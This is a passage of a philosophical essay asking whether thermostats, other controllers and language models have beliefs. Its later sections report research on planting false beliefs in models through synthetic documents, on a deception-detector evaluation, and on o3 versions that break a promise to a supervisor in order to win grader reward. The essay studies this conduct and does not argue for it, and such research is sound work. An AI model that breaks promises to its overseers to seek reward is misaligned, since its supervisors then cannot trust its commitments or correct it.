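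A proportional-integral controller solves this by also adding up past errors. If e is the present shortfall in degrees and S is the sum of all past shortfalls in degree-hours, a suitable rule for the heater is:

heat = 1500 e + 300 S

An hour at one degree too cold adds 1 to S, and an hour at one degree too warm subtracts 1. S stays the same only when the room is at exactly 20 °C, so the system can settle only at that temperature, where e is zero and all the heat comes from the summed-error term. That term must supply 15 × 150, or 2,250 watts, when it is 5 °C outside, and 25 × 150, or 3,750 watts, when it is −5 °C.

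The controller has no outdoor sensor, and its indoor sensor reads 20 °C on both days. But anyone who knows the house can work out the outdoor temperature by dividing the summed-error term by 150 and subtracting the result from 20. Someone might say the controller believes both that the room is at 20 °C and that it is freezing outside.

This claim has more in its favour than most claims about the reference thermostat. The summed-error term is a separate state that lasts, guides action and can vary while the room temperature stays the same. It also changes as a result of being wrong. If the outdoor temperature suddenly drops from 5 to −5 °C, the term is initially still 2,250 watts, so the house gets 1,500 watts too little and cools. The controller adds up the temperature errors until the term reaches 3,750 watts. This takes five degree-hours of error, for example ten hours at an average of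 half a degree too cold.

But the term doesn't follow the outdoor temperature if something else changes. Suppose open windows raise the loss to 250 watts per degree, or somebody leaves on an oven that gives off 1,500 watts:

| Situation | Summed-error term once settled | Outdoor temperature it suggests | Real outdoor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows shut, mild day | 2,250 W | 5 °C | 5 °C |
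| Windows shut, freezing day | 3,750 W | −5 °C | −5 °C |
| Windows open, mild day | 3,750 W | −5 °C | 5 °C |
| Oven on, mild day | 750 W | 15 °C | 5 °C |

If the summed-error term is about the weather, it is wrong in the last two rows, but if it is about how much heat the house needs from the heater to stay at 20 °C, it is right in all four. The second reading is better because the controller does the right thing each time, and on Millikan's account a state's content depends on what would make its use succeed. An observer can infer the weather from the term, as a landlord might infer a cold January from a heating bill, but this does not make the term about the weather. So if the term is a further belief, it is probably about the heat the house needs.

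Even that may be an overstatement. Suppose the heater can give only 3,000 watts. At −5 °C outside, the house then settles at 15 °C, and the term grows by 1,500 watts every hour although the house needs no more heat than before. After ten hours it has grown by 15,000 watts, as though it had become 100 °C colder outside. Engineers call this windup and usually limit the sum to prevent it. A person who thought the house needed 3,750 watts wouldn't change her mind because the heater was too small. When the heater can't respond, the term is just a running total and no longer estimates the need for heat.

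Controllers like this can also be described as making inferences. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory that brains work by reducing errors in their predictions, reports that a common controller with a third term, for how fast the error is changing, is a special case of such a system. The special case uses a very simple linear model of the world. This doesn't make the summed-error term a belief, for the same reason as with the governor. The term also fails Bennett's unity condition, because a single formula covers everything the controller does.

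### Must a good controller contain a model?

Several theorems seem to offer a shortcut. If every good controller must contain a model of what it controls, then perhaps every good thermostat must have something like beliefs about the house. The most famous is by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, judged a regulator by how little the outcomes vary, which they measured by entropy:

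H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero.

Suppose a room is cold on half of all mornings and mild on the rest. A regulator that heats it only on cold mornings makes it comfortable every day, so the outcome has an entropy of 0. A regulator that turns the heat on or off by coin toss leaves the room comfortable half the time, too cold a quarter of the time and too hot a quarter of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 1.5 bits.

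Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible always responds to the same event in the same way. In their notation, there is a mapping h: S → R from events in the system to actions by the regulator. If the best regulator responded to a cold morning in two ways with different results, favouring one would make the outcomes vary less, so the regulator wouldn't have been the best. If the two responses had the same result, the regulator could drop one and be simpler.

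This result is much weaker than the title implies. A rule that heats the room when it is cold and not when it is mild is a mapping of the required kind, but so is a rule that does the same thing whatever happens, so a "model" in this sense needn't contain anything we would recognise as a picture of the house. The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby admitted that others may do equally well without being models, but called them "unnecessarily complex". Finally, a regulator can have low entropy and still fail. One that heats the room whenever it is mild and never when it is cold has an entropy of 1 bit, so it scores better than the coin despite being wrong every morning.

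They also called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", though they said the theorem covers it too. Devices like thermostats regulate this way, acting only after an error has occurred. A cow exposed to icy air, by contrast, produces more heat before its blood cools, because its skin detects the cold.

John Wentworth, quoted in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, said the original paper had perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. Yet people still cite the theorem for more than it proves. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that the theorem implies nothing about consciousness, but grants that a thermostat "contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense". The theorem shows at most that a thermostat has a rule matching temperatures with switch positions, and Bennett used such a rule to argue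 that it has no beliefs.

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s, is more exact. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states a simple version. Suppose that the whole system always settles into perfect regulation, that the controller reacts to the rest of the system only when there is an error, and that its states can register what the outside world is doing. Then the controller must contain a copy of how the outside world changes:

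α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x))

Here x is a settled state of the whole system, γ picks out the controller's part of it, α moves the whole system forward one step, and α_C does the same for the controller alone. Run by itself, the controller goes through the same changes as it does when the world drives it. Wonham adds that if regulation stays perfect when the system's parameters vary enough, the controller must also use error feedback.

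His familiar example is the summed-error term. The sum S stays constant while the error is zero, so it copies a steady outdoor temperature but not a changing one. If the outdoor temperature falls by one degree an hour, the house needs an extra 150 watts each hour, and S grows fast enough only if the room stays half a degree too cold. To hold the room at exactly 20 °C, the controller would need a second sum that could keep rising by itself. To cancel the daily cycle of warm afternoons and cold nights perfectly, it would need a part that rises and falls once every 24 hours.

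This model is really in the device, where engineers can find it. But it copies a pattern of change and doesn't identify what is changing, so the same sum would work for a water tank with a steady leak. The principle doesn't apply to the reference thermostat, whose switch reacts to the temperature while the room is still within the 19 to 21 °C band. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, adds that there is no equally general result for nonlinear systems.

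In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) found one of the assumptions hard to motivate. They also showed that a controller with such a model can be interpreted as updating beliefs, but only in a simplistic way. Its "beliefs" change as the world changes, though its observations don't affect what it "believes" next. Most people, by contrast, would revise a belief about the weather after looking outside.

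Some of the same researchers then proved a theorem that covers thermostats and is openly about interpretation. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, start with an observer who decides which combined states of a device and its environment count as good. The device is a good regulator if there is some set R of good combinations that the system never leaves once it is in one of them. When the device is in state x, the observer ascribes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

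ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ R }

By the theorem, the device is a good regulator that stays in the set R exactly when these beliefs meet three conditions. They must change after each action and observation as a reasoner's could, allowing for some forgetting. They must always place the environment within the device's goal. And in at least one state, the device's belief must not be a contradiction.

We can work this out for a simplified thermostat. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the switch is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off, and the good temperatures are 19, 20 and 21 °C. The system then cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. So the thermostat believes that the room is at 19 or 20 °C when its switch is on, and at 20 or 21 °C when its switch is off.

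These beliefs differ from the ones McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat. The theorem requires it always to believe that its goal is satisfied, so it never believes that the room is too cold or too hot. If the morning starts at 18 °C with the switch on, this interpretation gives it the false belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, whereas McCarthy's gives it the true belief that the room is too cold.

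Virgo and colleagues accept that different observers may ascribe different beliefs to the same system, but they hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. An interpretation can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it always has the same belief, roughly that everything is as it should be. The thermostat has two possible beliefs, which overlap at 20 °C, so it is much closer to the doorstop than to a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

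The proportional-integral controller has far more possible beliefs. But if the windows may be open or shut, an integral term that has settled at 2,250 watts is interpreted as the belief "either it is 5 °C outside with the windows shut or 11 °C with them open". An observer could learn no more than that from the term, and the theorem can't make the belief more definite. The theorem also allows an interpretation for every environment the device could regulate, so a thermostat in a bedroom can have beliefs about an incubator. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of content.

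Ruffini offers another meaning for "contains a model", which is that knowing the regulator would shorten the shortest possible description of the world. If regulation makes the shortest description of what happens Δ bits shorter, and the regulator R shares M bits with the world W, he shows that explanations with M well below Δ are exponentially unlikely. His bound is:

P(W, R | record) ≤ C · 2^M · 2^−Δ

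Here C is a constant. Shared information is far from enough for belief, since a key shares a good deal of information with its lock and has no beliefs.

### A thermostat that learns a schedule

None of the devices discussed so far has a state about anything other than present conditions. Suppose a thermostat records when people turn its dial. For two weeks the family turns it up to 20 °C at seven on weekdays and at nine at weekends, and after that the thermostat makes these changes by itself.

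On a public holiday, a thermostat with stored heating times heats the house at seven while everybody is asleep. Somebody says, "It thinks it's a workday." This is more useful than saying that the reference thermostat thinks the room is cold. The family can't see the stored times, but the remark explains why the heat came on and lets them predict that it will probably come on at seven again the next day. An engineer who reads the stored times can make the same predictions without attributing a belief to the thermostat.

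Learning makes the biggest difference to Dretske's test. The record of weekday mornings controls the heater because of what happened on earlier weekday mornings in this house, much as the rat's inner state came to control its pressing through training. The makers didn't know when this family gets up, so they alone can't have settled what would count as a mistake about it. A mistake can also change how the thermostat behaves afterward. If somebody gets up on the holiday and turns the dial down, the thermostat may start the heater later the following week.

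It is still hard to say what the record is about. It could mean that the family will want 20 °C at seven or that the dial usually goes to 20 at seven, or it could just be an order to heat to 20 at seven. If the owner holds Kempton's valve theory and turns the dial to 30 every morning to warm the house faster, the thermostat learns to aim for 30. Its record is then correct if it is about the dial and wrong if it is about what the owner wants, and nothing the thermostat does shows which it is.

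Bennett would probably not credit this thermostat with beliefs either. It stores 336 settings, one for each half hour of the week, but one rule covers them all: heat the room to the setting stored for the current time. A second rule covers how the settings change. He might think differently if the thermostat also used footsteps, lights and running water to detect whether anyone was up.

### A controller that simulates the house

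The last device contains an equation for the house and tries out plans on it before acting. Take the same house, with a heater of 6,000 watts, and suppose that it takes 3,000 watt-hours to warm the house by one degree, ignoring losses. The controller keeps it at 17 °C overnight and has to reach 20 by seven. It simulates three starting times, using the forecast outdoor temperature:

| Heater starts | Room at 7:00 if it is 5 °C outside | Room at 7:00 if it is −5 °C outside |
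|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | 22.1 °C | 20.3 °C |
| 4:00 | 20.9 °C | 19.5 °C |
| 5:00 | 19.7 °C | 18.7 °C |

If the controller chooses the latest start that gets the room to 20 °C by seven, it starts at four when the forecast is 5 °C and at three when the forecast is −5 °C. The room is at 17 °C in both cases, so the controller is acting on cold that hasn't yet affected the house. If the forecast of −5 °C is wrong and the controller never checks its plan, the room will be at 22.1 °C by seven.

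In the simulating controller, the model is part of the device and not only an observer's way of describing it. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes systems that have a model from those that merely are one from an outside observer's point of view, and puts Watt's governor in the second group. Having a model may matter for imagination and for thinking about what would happen if things were different. We can check that the simulating controller has one by changing its stored figure for heat loss, which has no counterpart in the governor. If we raise the figure from 150 to 250 watts per degree, the controller will plan every morning as though the windows were open.

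The controller can also combine its states in new ways, pairing any forecast with any starting temperature, even if the two have never occurred together. It can be right about the house and wrong about the weather. Bechtel mentions that a system may need higher-level representations for planning, because it has to deal with things that aren't present. Wonham quotes the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who thought that an internal model lets us predict future events. The summed-error term can't make such predictions, although it too counts as an internal model in Wonham's sense.

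More recent theorems connect such models with doing many things well. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Richens and colleagues that an agent which does well on a rich enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an approximate model of how its environment changes. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible, on average, over suitable families of prediction tasks, its memory must keep the distinctions those tasks depend on. Both results are about what must be inside the agent, but they require a range of tasks, and a thermostat with one goal and one switch can succeed without knowing anything.

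Even the simulating controller may fail the unity condition. For this house, the time needed to warm up is

t = 20 ln[(L − 17) / (L − 20)] hours

where L is the outdoor temperature plus 40. An engineer could replace the simulation with this formula, and the controller would choose much the same starting times. Bennett's test concerns the variety of what a device does and responds to, and a simulation that serves one heater adds very little variety. If the device could also draw the curtains, close a window or ask someone to shut the door, "it does what it expects will warm the house" would cover cases that no single formula did. Someone who thinks that a belief is an inner state with a certain job would be more impressed by the simulation itself, even with only one heater.

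### The devices compared

In the table, "literal belief" refers to the cautious verdict that a device can really have a belief without having much else that people have. None of the five controllers comes close to supporting the bold verdict. Searle would presumably have denied that any of them has beliefs, since none of the additions makes a device more like a nervous system.

| Device | Does belief talk help with prediction? | Does a simpler description do as well? | What are its states about, and can they be wrong? | Is there a case for literal belief? |
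|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference thermostat | Hardly, because anyone who knows the dial setting and the temperature can use the rule | Yes, the rule about 19 and 21 °C | The room, by its makers' standard; a candle can make it wrong | Weak, because it does the same after a mistake as after a correct reading |
| Steam-engine governor | Hardly, because the arms and valve are in plain view | Yes, the angle of the arms sets the valve | Speed or load; the arms are briefly wrong about speed when it changes | Weak, because its description as an inferring agent would fit almost anything |
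| Proportional-integral controller | A little; "it hasn't noticed that the window is shut" predicts that the room will get too warm for a while | Yes, one formula with two terms | Probably the heat the house needs; wrong after a sudden change in the weather | Slightly better, because being wrong leads to a correction, but windup counts against it |
| Schedule learner | Yes, for a family that can't see the stored times | Mostly, two rules and a list of settings | The dial or the family's wishes; wrong on a public holiday | Moderate, because its own history helps to set the standard for mistakes |
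| Simulating controller | Yes, because it predicts how plans will change with the forecast | Yes for one heater, but probably not with many sensors and ways to act | The weather and the house, and it can be wrong about either one separately | The best of the five, because it combines separate states to work out what would happen |

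## Applying the tests to reactive robots and language models

In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his group at MIT began building robots that, unlike the simulating controller, had no model of their surroundings. One of them, Herbert, wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans. One part of its control system steered it towards anything that looked like a table, and another turned it to face anything that looked like a can. When the wheels stopped, the arm reached out, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. These parts hardly communicated, and none had a map of the offices or a plan for getting cans.

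Engineers call a system like this reactive, meaning that its output depends on its present input and little or no stored state. The reference thermostat, with its one bit of memory, is reactive too. Herbert does better than the thermostat on Bennett's unity condition, because "it does what tends to get it a can" covers its responses to several kinds of stimulus (a table shape, a can shape and a broken beam) with more than one kind of movement (steering and gripping). But a list of four or five reflexes covers the same behavior, so Bennett would probably have called belief talk about Herbert so-so at best.

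Brooks (1991) argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* that computer design had strongly influenced theories of thought, and that intelligence in living things is completely different. Critics took him to reject internal representation altogether. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical survey named after his earlier paper, quotes his reply that he had rejected explicit goals and AI's usual schemes for representing the world, but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". The bend of a thermostat's strip might just qualify as a partial model of this kind.

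### Knowledge without sentences

On one common view, a machine knows a fact only if its state encodes a sentence stating that fact or other sentences from which it follows. Herbert stores no sentence such as "There is a can ahead", so on this view it can't know that there is. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted this view with an approach called situated automata, which defines knowledge by how a machine's state relates to its surroundings. Roughly, a machine in state s knows that p if p is true in every situation in which the machine could be in state s.

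Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) pointed out in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* that knowledge of this kind can obey S5, a standard logic of knowledge, even if the machine stores no formulas. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, an online summary of their work, explains that a designer can describe what a robot should know and do, then compile the description into a circuit that contains no symbolic expressions.

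By this definition, a thermostat whose switch is off knows that the room is above 19 °C, as long as only the room can warm the strip. If a child might hold a candle under the strip, the switch could be off in a cold room, so the thermostat doesn't know that the room is above 19 °C, even on days when nobody has a candle. The thermostat can lack knowledge but can't have a false belief, which is also a limitation of Dretske's definition of information.

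S5 also implies that the thermostat knows far too much. It would know every theorem of arithmetic, because theorems are true in every situation, and it would know that it doesn't know who is in the room. S5 is a reasonable way for engineers to prove things about a circuit, but a poor guide to what the circuit believes.

### Shoham's light switch

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham wanted programmers to describe their programs in terms of beliefs, commitments and capabilities. In *Agent-oriented programming* (1993), he defined an agent as anything whose state somebody views as made up of such parts. Anything can be an agent on this definition, though he added that treating it as one isn't always helpful.

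Shoham's example of an unhelpful case is a light switch. We can describe it as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current whenever it likes, and does so exactly when it believes that we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. This description predicts the switch's behavior correctly as long as the switch works, but Shoham thought that it gains us nothing, because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

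He therefore required anyone who calls part of a machine a belief to do three things: give a precise theory of belief that roughly matches the ordinary word, show that the part obeys the theory, and show that the theory is useful for analysing or designing the machine. With McCarthy's criteria as the theory, the thermostat more or less meets the first two requirements but fails the third.

Computer networks can meet all of them. Engineers might say that processor B won't send its next message because it knows that processor A doesn't yet know that the network is working again. They could replace "knows" with statements about the states of all the processors, but Shoham pointed out that these would be complicated and unintuitive. The logic here is S5 again, so the same formal notion of knowledge can be useful for describing a network even though it adds nothing to a description of a thermostat.

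Shoham also observed that people stop explaining things in terms of minds as they learn how those things work. Young children, for example, say that clouds move because they follow us. Language models don't fit this pattern well. Their engineers can read every number inside them, but for most of what the models do, nobody has a simple mechanical description that could replace talk of beliefs.

### How reactive is a language model?

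A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates how likely each possible token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. The same text always leads to the same probabilities, whereas the thermostat can do either of two things at 20 °C, so in this narrow sense a language model is more reactive than the thermostat.

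But the text includes everything the model has already written. Many models write long working notes before they answer, and those notes affect what they write next. A text of 100,000 tokens, each one of about 130,000 possibilities, can store up to 1.7 million bits, compared with one bit for the thermostat's switch.

Developers also build agents that keep files between sessions and work on a task for hours. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes early examples that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a file, called its memory stream, that records its observations in plain English. A language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day, and all of this goes back into the file. The language model is reactive on its own, but combining it with the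 file produces a system that is not.

There are several places to look for a belief, as there were with the thermostat's strip and switch. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes beliefs that a person has even when asleep, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from judgments active at the moment. He says that a neural network's weights would encode the first kind, and its activations, the temporary values it computes from its input, would encode the second. For the agents in Smallville, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a belief is a sentence in the memory stream.

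### Writing down what it believes

Chalmers wants researchers to build systems that record an AI's most relevant beliefs, goals and similar attitudes as it runs, which he calls thought logging. A full log would be something like McCarthy's table of beliefs, but for a machine too complicated for anyone to write the table by hand. The log would have to record whole attitudes and not only topics, because a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

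Chalmers uses the thermostat to explain how little he needs to assume. He says it may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. He calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes", partly to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. The two states match McCarthy's more complex predicate for the thermostat, though Chalmers does not call them beliefs.

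Unlike the thermostat, language models make assertions, so McCarthy's criterion that a machine should believe what it asserts applies to them. But a language model may be playing a role, and it can be hard to tell when it is.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. They put this in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They then found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, though strong evidence against the claim sometimes worked. They also tried system prompts from MASK, an honesty test, that gave Gemini roles such as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. When they told it to stop roleplaying and talk about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini.

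They concluded that the Qwen prompt seems to change what Gemini believes about itself, whereas the MASK prompts only give it a role. So if Gemini says it is Qwen in one conversation and Gemini in another, it may be sincere both times, which matters to anyone trying to catch a model lying.

The result means that the state s in McCarthy's B(s, p) has to include the text as well as the weights. It also raises the same problem as the rewired thermostat, where we could keep the goal by changing the belief. Perhaps Gemini believes it is Qwen, or believes it is Gemini and wants to follow its instructions. Smith and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by changing the prompt to "Pretend you are Qwen". If the model was only following instructions, it should have stayed in character just as firmly, but it did so less firmly.

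Gemini's belief about which model it is could be real even if its system prompt can easily change it, because Gemini may have no better evidence than that prompt. A woman wouldn't start to think she was somebody else because of a line on a card, since she could check it against her face, her passport and years of memories. McCarthy also allowed new beliefs to come from messages.

### Planting a belief to see what it does

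To test whether attributing beliefs to a language model helps predict its behaviour, researchers can change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In one method, synthetic document finetuning, a second language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take some falsehood for granted, and the researchers train the first model further on them.

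In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts this way, usually one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Each time they used 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes usually bake at 450 °F, when the real figure is 350 °F. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without asking about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The trained models usually relied on the false fact, except when it was very implausible. So did models that had only read a persuasive system prompt. Editing a few of the weights directly worked badly.

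Saying that the model believes cakes bake at 450 °F therefore lets us predict what it will do in situations that nobody mentioned in training. A stronger test would be to predict an action from a belief and a goal together, since that is how beliefs explain what people do.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They wanted to know whether training teaches models to seek high scores from the automated grader instead of serving the people they work for. Usually the grader rewards what the developers want, so a model with either goal behaves the same way. The researchers therefore used documents to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only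 what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, not how AI systems act, so that neither copy could simply imitate behavior it had read about.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its coding task. The researchers tried this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run without safety training. They measured how often each copy broke its promise:

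| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model's belief that a grader rewards finished tasks is not enough to predict that it will break promises. To predict the 87%, we also need to suppose that the late version wants the grader's approval. If it had wanted to please OpenAI's leadership instead, we would expect the two figures to be reversed.

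Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose goals they knew. They trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Then they planted opposed beliefs about trivial coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The method mostly identified the right goal, though on three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

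They ran the same style tests on four versions of o3 from successive stages of training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preferences gained influence relative to those of the other parties, while the balance among the other parties changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later versions just follow any planted belief more readily.

A failed early experiment is also good evidence that the planted beliefs combine with others. In it, the researchers planted a belief about only one party's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The inference spoiled the measurement, but it is the kind of step from one belief to another that McCarthy's first criterion requires and that a thermostat never makes.

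In early trials, however, models could state the planted beliefs when asked but often failed to use them in their work. Even after the researchers changed the training to make the beliefs more prominent, the models seldom recalled them on some tasks. A state that a model can report but that doesn't otherwise affect what it does would be, at best, a belief only in a very weak sense.

### Looking for a simpler description

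We could predict the thermostat's behavior from the rule about 19 and 21 °C instead of from beliefs. For a language model, the obvious alternative to beliefs is "it predicts the next word". That description fits everything the model writes, so we can't use it alone to predict a particular output. To predict which temperature the model will write in the code for the smart oven, we would need to know which temperature it treats as likely, which is what we specify when we attribute a belief to it.

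The complete list of weights is another rival explanation, and it predicts everything the model does. But it is billions of numbers long, so Orseau and colleagues' reason for treating the Go program AlphaGo as an agent applies here too. A short list of reflexes could not easily replace the planted belief either. A request for code, a question about bakery safety and an estimate of a maintenance budget have no particular words in common. They are related because the temperature of an oven affects the answer to each.

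Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar argument about an agent in Smallville. Its file gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the party, little would unify those conversations. This is almost Bennett's condition, though they use it to support theories on which a believer is whatever we can interpret as rational.

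A sceptic can reply that the unity comes from outside the system, as a thermostat's purpose comes from its manufacturer. A language model may give consistent advice about ovens because it learned from the writing of bakers with consistent beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' experiment partly answers this. Probably no baker ever believed that 450 °F was the standard temperature for cakes, and the model that wrote the documents was only following instructions. So when the trained model uses this temperature in a new estimate, it isn't passing on the opinion of anybody who wrote its training texts.

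### Belief or playing along

The candle example raised the question of whether the thermostat's state was about the room or the strip. A similar question arises when a language model outputs the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F. The model may represent the claim as true, as what the user wants to hear, or as true in some story.

Slocum and colleagues tried to separate these by challenging the planted beliefs. They told models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense, asked them to find the mistakes in a text containing the false fact, and had another model argue against it over several turns. Beliefs from a system prompt often collapsed, while those from training on documents mostly survived. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. One model acknowledged that 350 °F was common advice and still chose 450 °F.

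This seems to conflict with Gemini's persistent claim to be Qwen, which also came from a system prompt. The cases may differ because the model was trained on a great deal of text about baking, but perhaps on little that indicates which model it is.

The researchers also looked inside the models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell from a network's activations whether the network treats a statement as true. On ordinary probes, most planted falsehoods looked true, including those from system prompts that had collapsed under pressure, so passing this test can't be enough for belief. The researchers then built stricter probes to look for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and truths. The results varied with how plausible the falsehood was:

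| Kind of falsehood | Example | Could the stricter probes detect it after training on documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly yes |
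| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly yes |

A probe that detects a falsehood may not be detecting disbelief. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up that difference instead. We can see all the numbers in a language model, but we don't know which of them would amount to believing, whereas we could open the thermostat's cover and see what each belief corresponded to.

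The model that learned the inverse cube law is the hardest to describe. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when researchers asked it to criticise a text stating the law, it could identify the law as false. McCarthy's rule keeps only the beliefs that the good predicates share, so it would probably leave the model with no belief either way about how gravity weakens with distance.

People can be inconsistent too. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, mention that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They know the ark was Noah's but don't notice the mistake. One odd answer therefore doesn't settle what a person or a model believes. But somebody who knew that gravity follows an inverse square law would be unlikely to use the wrong law in problem after problem.

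Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a fact in the prompt work like one learned in training. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, marking the fact at the start of each document, and then gave it new falsehoods marked in the same way. They counted a success only if the model acted on the falsehood without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time and the trained model 86%. When challenged, the trained model still gave up its new beliefs more easily than models trained on a single fact gave up theirs.

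Using a tool that reads the network's activations, the researchers found that the original model connected a false fact in its prompt with words such as "wrong". This reaction almost disappeared in the trained model. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. They warn that its later scores are harder to trust because the training targeted what they were measuring. They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes.

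The results from o3 raise a broader doubt about content. During training, a model usually gets the same reward for the true answer as for the answer the grader will accept, so its states may be about the world or about the grader's opinion of the world. Similarly, the schedule learner's record may be about the dial or the family's wishes. With the thermostat and the candle, only the makers could tell us which reading was right. But Højmark and colleagues could separate what the grader wanted from what the developers wanted, and the model's behaviour then favoured one reading.

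### Who would call it belief?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the most direct argument for literal belief. They review the main philosophical theories of belief and conclude that almost all imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for example, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. The agent that plans a party has many such dispositions.

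The reference thermostat seems to have them as well. If the room is too cold, turning on the heat tends to satisfy the goal of a comfortable room. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that several of these theories would also apply to much simpler systems. In a note, they respond on Dennett's behalf to the worry that some theories imply that thermometers have beliefs. They reply that attributing beliefs to a thing must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This condition excludes the thermometer and probably the thermostat, and the party planner easily meets it. Without such a condition, Searle could say that any theory in the survey that attributes beliefs to the thermostat is false and so can't support the claim that language agents have beliefs.

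Philosophers who count conscious experience as part of belief would be more doubtful. On Eric Schwitzgebel's theory, a language agent that isn't conscious could still be a borderline believer if it behaves and reasons in the right ways. Searle, who requires intrinsic intentionality, would say it has no beliefs, since a computer running a language model is no more like a nervous system than the thermostat is.

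Grzankowski and colleagues defend the more modest position that people's habit of ascribing beliefs to chatbots is a reasonable starting point, which good evidence could overturn. They apply this to states such as belief and knowledge, which they think require little of whatever has them, but they are more cautious about consciousness. They contrast chatbots with a rock, a puddle of mud and a system that gives canned answers. The thermostat, which has only two answers, would belong with the canned-answer system.

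They also defend this starting point against the argument that a model lacks an ability if it fails at simple tasks that require it. Some models can't count the letter r in "strawberry", usually because they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. This resembles bad eyesight more than an inability to count. Similarly, the textbook author's thermostat works but has a badly placed sensor. The defence is fair, but it only helps when there is already a plausible case that a system has beliefs, and nobody has made that case for the thermostat.

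Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, rejects this whole approach. He argues that a person who asserts something takes on a commitment that others can challenge and hold her responsible for. A language model produces sentences, but only the people who use them carry any responsibility. He therefore considers it a category mistake to credit the model with agency or understanding, however impressive its behaviour. He seems right that nobody can hold a chatbot to its word as they would a colleague. But if belief required this kind of responsibility, babies and dogs would have no beliefs either, which was also the problem with Davidson's demand.

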